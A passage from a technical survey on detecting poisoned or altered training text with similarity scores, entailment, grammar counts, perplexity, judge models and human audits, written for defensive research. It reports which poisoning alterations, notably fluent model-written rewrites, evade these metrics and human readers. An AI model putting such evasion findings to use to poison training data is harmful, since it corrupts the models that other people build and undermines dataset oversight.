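Cosine similarity can also be a poor guide to how much an alteration affects a system. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering a question. The researchers altered users' queries rather than training text. They padded the queries with irrelevant detail, made them more formal or more ambiguous, or added typing errors to 10 or 25 per cent of the words.

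The padded queries were the furthest from the originals by cosine similarity, but they often harmed retrieval less than the ambiguous queries or those with many typing errors. On a set of general questions, the BGE retriever found 64.6 per cent of the relevant documents in its top five results with the original queries, 55.1 per cent with padded queries, 51.6 per cent with ambiguous queries and 34.4 per cent when a quarter of the words had typing errors. On biomedical questions, however, padding harmed retrievers that match words instead of embeddings more than the other changes did.

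Perçin and colleagues concluded that changes in similarity could not fully account for the drops in performance. Part of the mismatch may arise because the encoder they used to measure similarity was not one of the retrievers. Anyone who uses cosine similarity to estimate damage has the same problem, because the encoder that scores the text is rarely the system that will use it. The experiment doesn't show how altered training text would affect a model.

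### Adding an entailment model

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Running it in both directions on each pair adds information that a cosine lacks. Li and colleagues treat two sentences as paraphrases when each implies the other. For the museum sentence, the possible results are:

| Clean implies altered | Altered implies clean | Interpretation | Example of an altered text |
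|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same meaning | "visitors are admitted to the museum from nine until five" |
| Yes | No | Information lost | "the museum opens at nine" |
| No | Yes | Information added | "the museum opens at nine, closes at five and has a café" |
| No | No | Claims changed, or some lost and others added | "the museum opens at five and closes at nine" |

Cosine similarity is still useful for finding texts that differ greatly from their originals, and the entailment model is meant to catch the small edits it misses.

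Entailment takes only modestly more computation than the cosine when the pairs are known. For 10,000 pairs, the cosine requires 20,000 runs of the encoder on one text each, and entailment requires 20,000 runs on two texts each. The difference is much larger if the pairing has been lost and every altered text has to be compared with every clean one. The cosine can reuse the same 20,000 embeddings, but entailment in both directions takes 200 million runs. Long texts also have to be split and aligned sentence by sentence, and an alignment error can look like a change in meaning. People then have to review the flagged pairs, including about 300 false alarms in 10,000 texts if the model wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless rewrites.

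Accuracy is a bigger concern. When Frias used an entailment model in place of the cosine, the model's AUROC was 0.831 on his first set of texts but 0.533 on the second. With so few texts, the second figure is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71), but it gives no reason to trust the model on unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that an entailment model had already classified as contradictions with more than 90 per cent confidence, so their results show that such a model can catch edits that embeddings miss, but not how many edits the model misses.

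The best way to find out is to test the model on the dataset itself. We can take a few hundred clean texts, change a number, a negation or a role in each, and count how many of the changes the model flags. We can then run it on the rewrite control to count false alarms. A short script can find changed numbers without a model by extracting the figures from both texts and listing those that differ.

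## Grammar errors and fluency

Unlike ROUGE and semantic similarity, grammar-error counts and perplexity can be computed without the original of each text. They don't detect most factual changes (swapping the museum's hours adds no grammar error), but they can show whether the writing has become more or less grammatical or predictable. A change in either direction means the text differs from the original.

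### How a rule-based checker finds errors

The published counts discussed below come from LanguageTool, an open-source program. It splits a text into sentences and words, looks up each word's possible parts of speech, and compares the result with a large collection of hand-written patterns. These patterns catch errors such as "a" before a vowel sound or a word typed twice. A spelling component flags words missing from its dictionary. Each flag includes a position, a rule name and a category such as spelling, punctuation or grammar.

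A grammar checker flags text that matches a pattern, so it flags some correct text and misses some errors. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is wrong because "key" needs "is". A rule that checks only neighbouring words would miss this error because "cabinets are" looks correct on its own.

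### Dividing by length and excluding flags

Longer texts contain more errors, so the count has to be divided by the number of words:

grammar-error rate = 1,000 × flags ÷ words

Counting errors per text can mislead when texts differ in length. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported an average of 10.03 flagged errors per clean IMDB film review and 3.76 per clean sentence from SST-2, another film-review dataset. But the IMDB reviews had about 231 words each and the SST-2 sentences about 19, so SST-2 had a far higher error rate, at about 195 flagged errors per 1,000 words compared with about 43 for IMDB.

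One grammar-checker flag for every five words is too many for published film criticism. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) notes that SST-2 texts have an unusual format, with sentences and names starting in lower case and extra spaces around punctuation. A grammar checker treats these as errors, although the reviewers didn't make them.

Flags of this kind say little about grammar and are better left out of the main count:

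- **Names and technical terms.** The dictionary lacks many of them, and a text that repeats one surname forty times can get forty flags.
- **Code, web addresses and tables.** It is simplest to remove these before running the checker.
- **Dialect.** An American English setting flags "colour", and many rules treat non-standard dialects as mistakes.
- **Formatting.** This includes capitals, spacing and line breaks that come from how somebody stored the text.

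Researchers should choose the exclusions on the clean dataset before looking at the altered one, then apply them to both. Otherwise it is easy to keep excluding rules until the difference disappears. Reporting the excluded flags separately also helps, because an alteration may show up only there. In *Punctuation Matters!*, inserting one rare word into each news text left the average at 1.18 errors. Li and colleagues inserted three rare words into texts from the same news dataset, and the average rose from 5.89 to 8.24. The difference would be explained if the spelling component was on in one study and off in the other.

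Even the clean averages differ by a factor of five (1.18 and 5.89) for the same dataset and checker, so an error count from one study can't serve as a baseline for another.

### Comparing two error rates

Suppose that the clean and altered datasets have 200,000 words each, and that the checker flags 2,400 errors in the clean text and 2,000 in the altered text. The rates are 12 and 10 per 1,000 words, and their ratio is 10/12 = 0.83. For a rough 95 per cent interval, we work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

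√(1/2,400 + 1/2,000) = 0.030

Dividing and multiplying 0.83 by e^(1.96 × 0.030) gives an interval of 0.79 to 0.88. The whole interval is below 1, so by this calculation the error rate fell by more than chance would explain.

The test should be two-sided. A test that looks only for an increase in errors would miss the measurable change in this dataset, where a language model may have rewritten the text and corrected the mistakes.

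The interval is only rough because the formula treats flags as independent, and they tend to cluster. A careless writer makes many mistakes in one document, and a misspelt name may recur on every page. Clustered flags therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent flags would.

Suppose each side consists of 200 documents of 1,000 words. If flags were independent, the count per clean document would have a standard deviation of about √12 = 3.5. Suppose the standard deviation is actually 12 on the clean side, because a few documents have dozens of flags, and 10 on the altered side. The standard error of the log ratio then rises from 0.030 to 0.10, and the interval becomes 0.69 to 1.01. The totals are the same, but the interval now includes 1, so an unchanged error rate cannot be ruled out.

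Resampling whole documents takes clustering into account without a formula:

1. Draw 200 documents at random from each side, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Add up the flags and words on each side, and compute the ratio of the two rates.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the ratios.

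If we know which clean text each altered version came from, we draw the two together instead. This usually gives a narrower interval, since a text with many errors tends to have many in both versions. If the documents come in groups, such as pages from one website, we should draw whole groups.

### Perplexity and the model that computes it

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. For a text of T tokens,

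perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The text is as hard to predict as one in which the model has to choose between four equally likely tokens at every step.

Perplexity can detect oddities that no rule covers. In *Punctuation Matters!*, inserting rare words raised the average perplexity from 47.4 to 82.8 without changing the error count. Replacing some punctuation marks with unusual combinations raised perplexity to between 87 and 91, with almost no change in the error count.

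As with embeddings, a small edit barely changes the perplexity of a long text. If a 20-token text has a perplexity of 50, inserting one token with a model probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to 80, ignoring any effect on the tokens that follow. In a 200-token text with the same initial perplexity, the same insertion raises it only to 52.5.

Perplexity doesn't measure grammar either. The cabinet sentence contains a common grammatical mistake, and a correct sentence about an unusual subject may be much less likely. Wang and colleagues tested how well six open-weight language models could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by average log-probability, the quantity inside the perplexity formula. On BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ only slightly, the grammatical sentence scored higher in 75 to 79 per cent of pairs. When sentences were compared across pairs,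 the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. So anyone who has the pairs should compute the change in log-probability for each one, not just compare the two overall averages.

The score also depends heavily on the model that computes it. A model finds text easier to predict if it resembles the model's training data, and if the clean text was part of that data, almost any edit will look like a loss of fluency. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so T varies between models and their perplexities aren't comparable. Naming the model may not be enough to make scores comparable. Li and colleagues and *Punctuation Matters!* both used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but reported perplexities of 107.1 and 47.4 for clean text from the same news dataset. Studies can also disagree about whether an edit raises or lowers perplexity. When Li and colleagues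 inserted a fixed sentence about a 3D film into SST-2 texts, perplexity rose from 234.9 to 241.5. You and colleagues inserted a nearly identical phrase into the same dataset, also scored the result with GPT-2, and found that perplexity fell by 146 on average.

A few extreme texts can dominate an average of perplexities. In You and colleagues' study, rewriting by a language model lowered the average perplexity on a dataset of abusive tweets by more than 2,800. The clean average must have been above 2,800, since perplexity can't fall below 1. In Li and colleagues' study, the clean averages were between 30 and 235. Extreme texts have less effect on the median, or on an average of log-probabilities that is converted to perplexity only at the end.

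### Altered text that is cleaner than the original

Early poisoning methods made text worse, so researchers got used to treating fewer errors and lower perplexity as better. Language models broke that link in 2023. Li and colleagues compared rewrites by ChatGPT with four older kinds of alteration on five datasets of reviews and news. These are the averages over the five datasets. (The paper labels the similarity score BERTScore but computed it with SBERT.)

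| Text | Errors per text | Perplexity | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.92 | 92.4 | – |
| Rare words inserted | 15.65 | 185.3 | 0.94 |
| Fixed sentence inserted | 13.17 | 111.5 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrased into a fixed sentence structure | 5.36 | 147.6 | 0.72 |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 3.92 | 141.5 | 0.83 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 1.15 | 37.6 | 0.78 |

The ChatGPT rewrites had about a fifth as many errors as the clean text and less than half its perplexity, which the paper presents as better stealth. But a large improvement makes a dataset differ from the clean one just as a large deterioration would. Which altered dataset is closest to the clean one depends on the measure. The one with the fixed sentence structure is closest in error count, the one with the inserted sentence in perplexity, and the one with inserted rare words in similarity.

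The error counts match partly because paraphrasing shortened the text. One clean product review in the paper has 28 words, including the typing error "sterling sliver". Its paraphrase into the fixed structure has 12 words and leaves out most of the complaint. A text that loses more than half its words will usually lose errors too. Li and colleagues also compared how often different sentence structures occurred, which did reveal the paraphrases. On the news dataset, the cross-entropy between the structures in the training data and those in a clean sample was 1.34 when the training data contained the paraphrases, 1.24 when it contained ChatGPT rewrites, and 1.21 when it was clean.

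The error counts for inserted text look unreliable. On the IMDB reviews, the average rose from 10.0 to 27.4 flags when one five-word sentence was added. Five words can hardly account for seventeen extra flags, so the clean and altered files probably differed in some other way, perhaps in formatting.

Formatting may also explain much of ChatGPT's advantage on SST-2, where the grammar-error count fell from 3.76 to 0.21. You et al. converted their own model-written texts to SST-2's unusual format before scoring them, and the count fell by only 0.4 to 1.3, depending on the style of the rewrite. The two studies used different prompts, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, the original and rewritten texts should have the same capitalization and spacing before they are run through a grammar checker.

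On most datasets and styles, You and colleagues still found that model-written text had fewer errors and lower perplexity than the originals. They also computed similarity and MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two collections of text resemble each other. The results for news texts were:

| Alteration | Change in perplexity | Change in errors per text | Similarity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
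| Rare character strings inserted | +14.6 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Fixed phrase inserted | +24.3 | −0.3 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased into a fixed sentence structure | +148.9 | +5.8 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten by a language model | −17.6 | −1.8 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Similarity and MAUVE scores place the crude insertions far closer to the originals than the rewrites. The last two rows have the same scores on both measures, although one kind of rewriting added nearly six grammar errors per text and the other removed almost two. The grammar count is useful here because it separates garbled text from tidy text.

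The similarity scores of 0.06 are hard to believe for rewrites meant to keep the topic. Unrelated texts would be expected to score that low, so the researchers may have compared the rewrites with the wrong originals. Two of them later used the same encoder on film reviews in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, where model-written texts scored around 0.6, compared with about 0.2 in the 2023 study. Insertions still scored higher than model-written texts in the later study, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

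You et al. acknowledge that text can look natural by perplexity and error count but still be out of place in its dataset. For example, perfectly formed sentences would stand out among hurried tweets. This is another reason to treat a drop in the error rate as a finding.

### What readers noticed

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) compared automatic scores with the judgements of seven students who were native English speakers. The students rated from 1 to 5 how well altered film reviews kept the original meaning, then picked out suspicious texts from a mixture of altered and clean ones. The study reported perplexity and similarity but didn't count grammar errors.

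| Alteration | Similarity | Change in perplexity | Meaning kept | Altered texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase inserted | 0.82 | −123 | 3.27 | 22% |
| Paraphrased into a fixed sentence structure | 0.69 | −197 | 2.10 | 38% |
| Rewritten by a model, biblical style | 0.58 | −271 | 3.69 | 36% |
| Rewritten by a model, tweet style | 0.60 | −245 | 3.83 | 54% |
| Rewritten by a model, no style specified | 0.65 | −267 | 3.91 | 94% |

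The inserted phrase had the highest similarity to the original text but was the easiest alteration to spot. Perplexity was no better a predictor of what readers would notice. The biblical and plain rewrites lowered it by almost the same amount, but readers missed 36 per cent of the biblical rewrites and 94 per cent of the plain ones. Words such as "behold" and "lo" are predictable in biblical prose but odd in a film review.

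The percentages come from only 20 texts per alteration, each judged by seven people. Detection was also easier than it would be in practice, because half the texts on each page were altered and the readers had practised on examples. The inserted phrase appeared on all 20 pages, so readers could recognise it by its repetition, which no score for a single text can measure. However, the researchers had restored normal capitals and punctuation, so readers had no formatting clues.

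Human judgements need a clean baseline as much as automatic scores do. You et al. first asked crowd workers whether film-review texts were positive or negative, and the majority verdict matched the original label for only 103 of 199 clean texts, about what guessing would achieve. Five graduate students doing the same task matched it for 97 of 100. Without the clean texts, the researchers could have mistaken the crowd workers' poor performance for an effect of altering the texts.

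### Alternatives to rule-based checkers

A language model may contain more information about grammar than we can tell from its probabilities. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They ran both versions through a model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two using the model's internal numbers at the last token. They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

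On CoLA, a collection of such sentences, the probe's AUROC was about 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the model, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for log-probability. A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages, for which rule-based checkers often have fewer patterns. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.83 on Swedish and 0.65 on Russian, while log-probability scored 0.66 and 0.47.

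The probe did worse than log-probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". The probe is therefore a purer test of grammar, but perplexity is more likely to rise when a statement is false. For example, a good model may assign a slightly lower probability to a sentence saying that a museum opens at five in the afternoon, because that is an unusual opening time.

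Nobody in these studies tested the probe on poisoned data. It was trained on randomly inserted words, so it would probably catch the crude insertions described above, but fluent rewriting leaves little for it to detect. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial services don't provide.

An easier method is to ask a language model whether each sentence is acceptable. Wang and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 to check their training data. The model accepted 93.72 per cent of 5,000 undamaged sentences and 6.28 per cent of 5,000 damaged ones. (The two figures add up to exactly 100, so one may have been calculated from the other.) The damage was often severe, and errors in real text are usually subtler, so the model would probably miss more of them. At the reported rate, it would also reject about 630 of every 10,000 sentences in an unaltered dataset. Some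 of those sentences may be faulty, but the clean dataset's rejection rate still has to be measured as a baseline for the altered one's.

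## Logical consistency

A text can be fluent, grammatical and close to its original by every score described so far, and still make no sense. A check for logical consistency should find such text. But people use "logical consistency" for three different properties, and each needs its own method.

### Three properties, none of which is truth

Suppose the clean text is "the museum opens at nine and closes at five, so it is open for eight hours". Each of these altered versions has only one fault:

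| Altered version | Contradicts itself | Contradicts the original | Reasoning follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean text, plus "entry is free; tickets cost six euros" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "the museum opens at ten and closes at six, so it is open for eight hours" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "the museum opens at nine and closes at five, so it is free on Sundays" | No | No | No |

These properties don't show whether a text is true. The version with the changed hours may be the true one if the museum has changed its timetable since the clean text was written. The clean text would pass all three checks even if the museum had closed for good. The only safe inference is that when two statements in a text contradict each other, at least one is false.

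Instructions to language models often fail to separate internal consistency from factual accuracy. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the reliability of web articles. One criterion in their prompt covers both contradictions within a statement and contradictions with "facts that are easily confirmable", so a low score could mean that the text is incoherent or that it is coherent but wrong.

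### Contradictions inside a text

An entailment model compares two passages, so the obvious way to check a single text for contradictions is to run the model on every pair of sentences. A text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 703 for 38 sentences. If the model wrongly reports a contradiction in one pair out of 1,000, and these errors are independent, it will flag about half of all consistent texts of that length (1 − 0.999^703). With one error in 100 pairs, it will flag nearly all such texts.

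It therefore helps to discard most pairs first. *LegalWiz* (2025), which deals with contradictions in synthetic legal documents, filters the sentence pairs and runs a public entailment model, bart-large-mnli, on the rest. A language model then reassesses the pairs that the entailment model labelled as contradictions or labelled with a confidence of 0.7 or less, and people verify the result. Comparing pairs still misses some contradictions. For example, "the museum opens at nine", "it is open for six hours" and "it closes at five" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

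A language model can instead read the whole text and act as a judge. It needs a rubric, which is a written definition of the fault with rules for borderline cases. A rubric for internal contradictions might read:

1. Report a contradiction only if two or more statements cannot all be true of the same thing at the same time.
2. Use only the text. A false statement is not a contradiction.
3. Ignore grammar, style and weak arguments.
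4. Quote the statements that clash, or answer "none".

The quotations let a person check the verdict quickly, provided the judge doesn't quote too much of the document. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both whether the quoted sentences included the faulty one and what share of them were faulty. They also tried asking the judge repeatedly. Whenever it found a contradiction, they deleted the sentences it had quoted and asked again, until it found nothing more. They then used a final request to prune the list of quoted sentences. On 891 documents, about half of which contained one inconsistent sentence, this procedure produced better evidence than asking once, but it gave no clear advantage in deciding whether a document was inconsistent.

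Language models used as judges have been poor at detecting contradictions within a single document. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), their accuracy ranged from 0.006 to 0.456, depending on the model and the prompt, while contradictions between two documents were much easier to detect. The models included Claude 3 Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, both now old. Newer and larger models may do better, but *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which tested open-weight models on chains of reasoning, leaves that question for future work. It also leaves open whether models identify some contradictions in their reasoning but omit them from the answer.

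Clean text also contains contradictions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, sampled 700 facts from the English Wikipedia and had a language-model system search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3 per cent of the sample. That is a lower bound, since the system may have missed others. In one example, an article dates a French duchy's title to 1515 while a table elsewhere puts it 23 years earlier, though each page may be consistent by itself.

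In a larger collection of facts, 54.7 per cent of the contradictions were numerical, and in 42 per cent of those the numbers, often years, differed by one. The best fully automatic system separated contradicted facts from the others with an AUROC of only 0.751. So we can't treat a few contradictions in an altered dataset as a sign of tampering until we know how many the clean dataset has.

### Contradictions of the clean original

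For a short pair, running an entailment model in both directions is enough, as described above for paraphrases. For longer texts, we can split the original into atomic facts, short statements that a reader can verify separately. The judge then decides whether the altered text supports, refutes or doesn't address each fact. Refuted facts are contradictions, and unaddressed facts are omissions. Neither count includes added claims that the original never addressed, so we also have to split the altered text into facts and check them against the original.

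A single overall score loses this detail. Chandra and colleagues had three language models rate how much of an original text someone could recover from its altered version, taking facts, meaning and readability together. Texts with changed or missing numbers averaged 50 out of 100, close to the 55 for texts in which some passages had their words shuffled, even though the false figures look normal and the shuffled passages are obvious gibberish.

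The closest recent evidence on larger models comes from law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a cited source does not support a claim. They caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5 to 60.6 per cent in court opinions and 51.5 to 82.7 per cent in legal briefs. The models often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic, and a small factual edit can escape a judge model for the same reason. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's recall from 48.5 to 59.8 per cent on court opinions and from 64.0 to 82.0 per cent on briefs, but higher recall generally came with more false alarms.

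Results also depend on the model. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5 found more than 80 per cent of misquotations and misrepresented sources, while weaker models found about half. These tests check whether a source supports a claim, which is not quite the same as checking whether two texts contradict each other.

Even with the model fixed, the error rates depend on how one uses it. *TWIST* (2026) tested whether systems notice contradictions in a long record of conversations. Three of the systems used GPT-4o:

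| How GPT-4o received the record | Contradictions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Through a deployed memory system | 42% | 2% |
| Through a simple search for relevant passages | 97% | 43% |
| As the full record | 95% | 63% |

The prompts also differed, so how the record was stored may not explain the whole gap. Anyone who changes the prompt, passage length or model still has to measure the judge's error rates again.

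### Reasoning in code and mathematics

Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it. We first check that the program parses and that the libraries and functions it calls exist. Then we write tests that the clean version passes and run them on the altered version, in an isolated environment because the code is untrusted. A failed test shows that the behaviour has changed. A pass applies only to the cases tested, and code that still runs may be bad training material.

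Checking code for logical consistency depends mostly on running tests, as the code from Poison Fountain shows. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues found that 99.7 per cent of it was syntactically valid. Only 3.0 per cent of its imports failed to resolve, compared with 10.0 per cent in The Stack, a public collection of real code. One sample had its two branches swapped, so it discarded a value when there was one and tried to save it when there was none. Every function it called was real, so only running the code or reading it closely would expose the fault. A cruder check, which compared names in the code with a list of known ones, was useless because it flagged 61.5 per cent of genuine names as invented.

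In mathematics, each step needs checking as well as the final answer. Suppose a solution reads "three tickets at 8 euros cost 24 euros; a 10 per cent discount takes off 4.20; the total is 21.60". The total is right, but the discount should be 2.40, so a model trained on this text would be trained on a wrong step followed by a right answer. A script can recompute each line of arithmetic. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs, can check each step of a derivation if somebody first translates it into the program's language. Checking most other reasoning requires a judge model or a person.

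It also helps to record the first faulty step separately. If the solution had continued correctly from 4.20 to a total of 19.80, the subtraction would be valid even though the total is wrong, so marking both lines as reasoning errors would count one mistake twice.

### Human annotation and the Poison Fountain audit

When no program can determine whether a text is sound, people have to label a sample. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable, and drew 322 of the remaining 1,971. Three annotators read each document and marked it defective if it contained a nonexistent function, a misused real one, a false factual claim or broken logic. A majority marked 219 documents defective, which is 68.0 per cent of the sample, with a 95 per cent interval of 62.7 to 72.9. The rate was 66.5 per cent for code and 69.6 per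 cent for prose.

This is not a rate of logical inconsistency, because the definition includes plain falsehoods. Broken logic alone occurred in 59.6 per cent of the documents. (The paper calls it the most common defect in both code and prose, yet gives 56.7 per cent for broken logic in code and 57.9 per cent for misused functions. An entailment model comparing sentences could easily miss that contradiction.)

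The annotators' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each labelled 68 per cent of documents defective at random would agree on about 56 per cent of documents (0.68² + 0.32²). A kappa of 0.92 therefore means that two annotators agreed on about 97 per cent. This shows that they applied the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules or the labels were right. The sample also contained only Poison Fountain documents, so we can't tell how far 68.0 per cent is above normal without real documentation and code labelled under the same rules.

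Zhang and colleagues then gave the annotators' instructions to six language models and compared the models' labels with the human labels. Here kappa measures each model's agreement with the human majority.

| Annotator | Documents flagged | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 68.0% | – | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
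| DeepSeek-V3.2 (261 documents only) | 69.3% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 0.16 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.4-mini's overall flag rate is close to the human rate, partly because its errors cancelled out. Its accuracy and flag rate imply that it missed roughly 42 defective documents and flagged roughly 32 sound ones. The models came closer to people on nonexistent functions and false facts, which a reader can often check from a single line. All six models flagged broken logic and misused functions less often than people did, and finding those problems usually requires reading the whole document.

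### Quality filters do not check logic

A classifier used to filter pre-training data can accept illogical text. Zhang and colleagues tested one that helps to select text for DCLM-baseline, a public pre-training dataset. On its own, the classifier accepted 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's prose, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages from an unfiltered web crawl. It also accepted 89.7 per cent of the output of another tool, Iocaine, whose pages contain titles, metadata and links but no article. The complete DCLM-baseline pipeline, which applies other rules first, kept only 0.1 per cent of the Poison Fountain prose and none of the Iocaine pages.

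The filters did not separate sound documents from defective ones. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of unfiltered GitHub code. Of the audited code, 66.5 per cent was defective before filtering and 65.2 per cent after. The FineWeb filters kept 27 of the 158 audited prose documents. The defective share rose from 69.6 per cent to 85.2 per cent (23 of 27), but with so few documents the rise could be chance.

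Poison Fountain's effect on models is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the filters on three published sets of poisoned data that other researchers had shown to change a model's behaviour. The sets were film reviews, code and preference data, and every poisoned document had a clean counterpart. The share of documents that survived filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions. This largest gap occurred when one pipeline kept more of the poisoned preference data than of the clean version.

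### Correcting the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still yield a usable defect rate for a whole dataset if we know how often it errs. Let d be the true share of defective texts, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of defective texts that it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of sound texts that it flags). Flags come from both groups, so

observed rate = s × d + f × (1 − d) = f + (s − f) × d

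Solving for d gives the correction:

d = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the figures for two datasets might be:

| True defect rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 13.0% |

The second dataset's defect rate is two and a half times the first's, but the judge flags its texts only about a sixth more often. The correction recovers the true rates, since (0.112 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.02 and (0.130 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.05. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) adapted it to language models.

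The formula requires that s be greater than f, and it gives a negative estimate when the observed rate is below f. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two points from different reviews were similar, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent. The researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was lower. A judge that misses most defects can make the observed rate far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) calculates that if a judge finds only a fifth of defects and raises no false alarms, a flag rate of 10 per cent means that about half of the items are defective. A flag rate near zero from such a judge is therefore almost no evidence that few items are defective.

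The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because people have to estimate s and f from texts labelled by hand. If the judge scores n texts, and people have labelled m₀ sound and m₁ defective ones to measure its errors, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of approximately

√[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − d)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + d² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)

where o is the observed rate. For the dataset with 2 per cent defects, 10,000 judged texts and 200 hand-labelled texts of each kind, this comes to 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is about 7 points either way, far too wide to distinguish 2 per cent from 5 per cent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so most of the labelling should go to sound texts.

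If people labelled 400 random texts from the dataset and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 1.4 points. So when defects are rare, a judge like this one is more useful for finding suspicious texts than for estimating how many there are. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when comparing chatbot answers. For the same amount of human labelling, none of the seven judges they examined could improve on the precision achieved by people alone, although one did on an easier benchmark.

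### Validating the judge on both datasets

The correction works for datasets with different defect rates as long as s and f are the same in both, but alteration can change them. If a language model rewrites the altered dataset and removes the clumsy sentences that tend to mislead the judge, the false-alarm rate there might fall from 0.10 to 0.07. With 5 per cent defects, the judge would then flag 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.95 = 10.15 per cent of the altered texts, fewer than the 11.2 per cent it flags in the clean dataset. Correcting this with the clean dataset's false-alarm rate gives a defect rate of 0.25 per cent. The altered dataset would appear to have an eighth as many defects as the clean one, when it has two and a half times as many.

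Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data when using a judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when the correction used the same error rates for both models, it put that model 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing the more accurate model's answers. Its sensitivity minus false-alarm rate was 0.09 for those answers and 0.38 for the other model's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was this wide because the judge barely did better than guessing on the more accurate model's answers, which leaves any correction little information to use.

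Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each side, with confidence intervals. He got better results from PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found in a hand-labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

To validate a judge for a poisoning check, we can mix random samples from the two datasets and have people label the texts without knowing which dataset each came from. Planting errors in clean text, as described above for entailment models, takes less labour. However, *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of automated peer review, warns on the basis of a small manual audit that contradictions written by a language model may not resemble genuine errors. A judge that finds 90 per cent of planted errors may therefore find a much smaller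 share of the errors in the poisoned dataset.

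## From scores on texts to a verdict on the dataset

Counting a judge's verdicts on single texts gives a defect rate for the dataset, once we correct for the judge's errors. People usually average pair scores such as ROUGE or the cosine between embeddings, but that average measures how far a typical text has moved from its own original, not how far apart the two datasets are.

### Why an average over pairs is not a distance between datasets

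Suppose somebody shuffles a dataset of 10,000 recipes, so that record 1 now holds the recipe from record 7,204. If each record is compared with the original in the same position, almost every pair consists of two unrelated recipes, and the average similarity is very low. But both versions contain the same recipes, so no test that ignores order could tell them apart, and a model trained on the texts in random order would learn the same from either.

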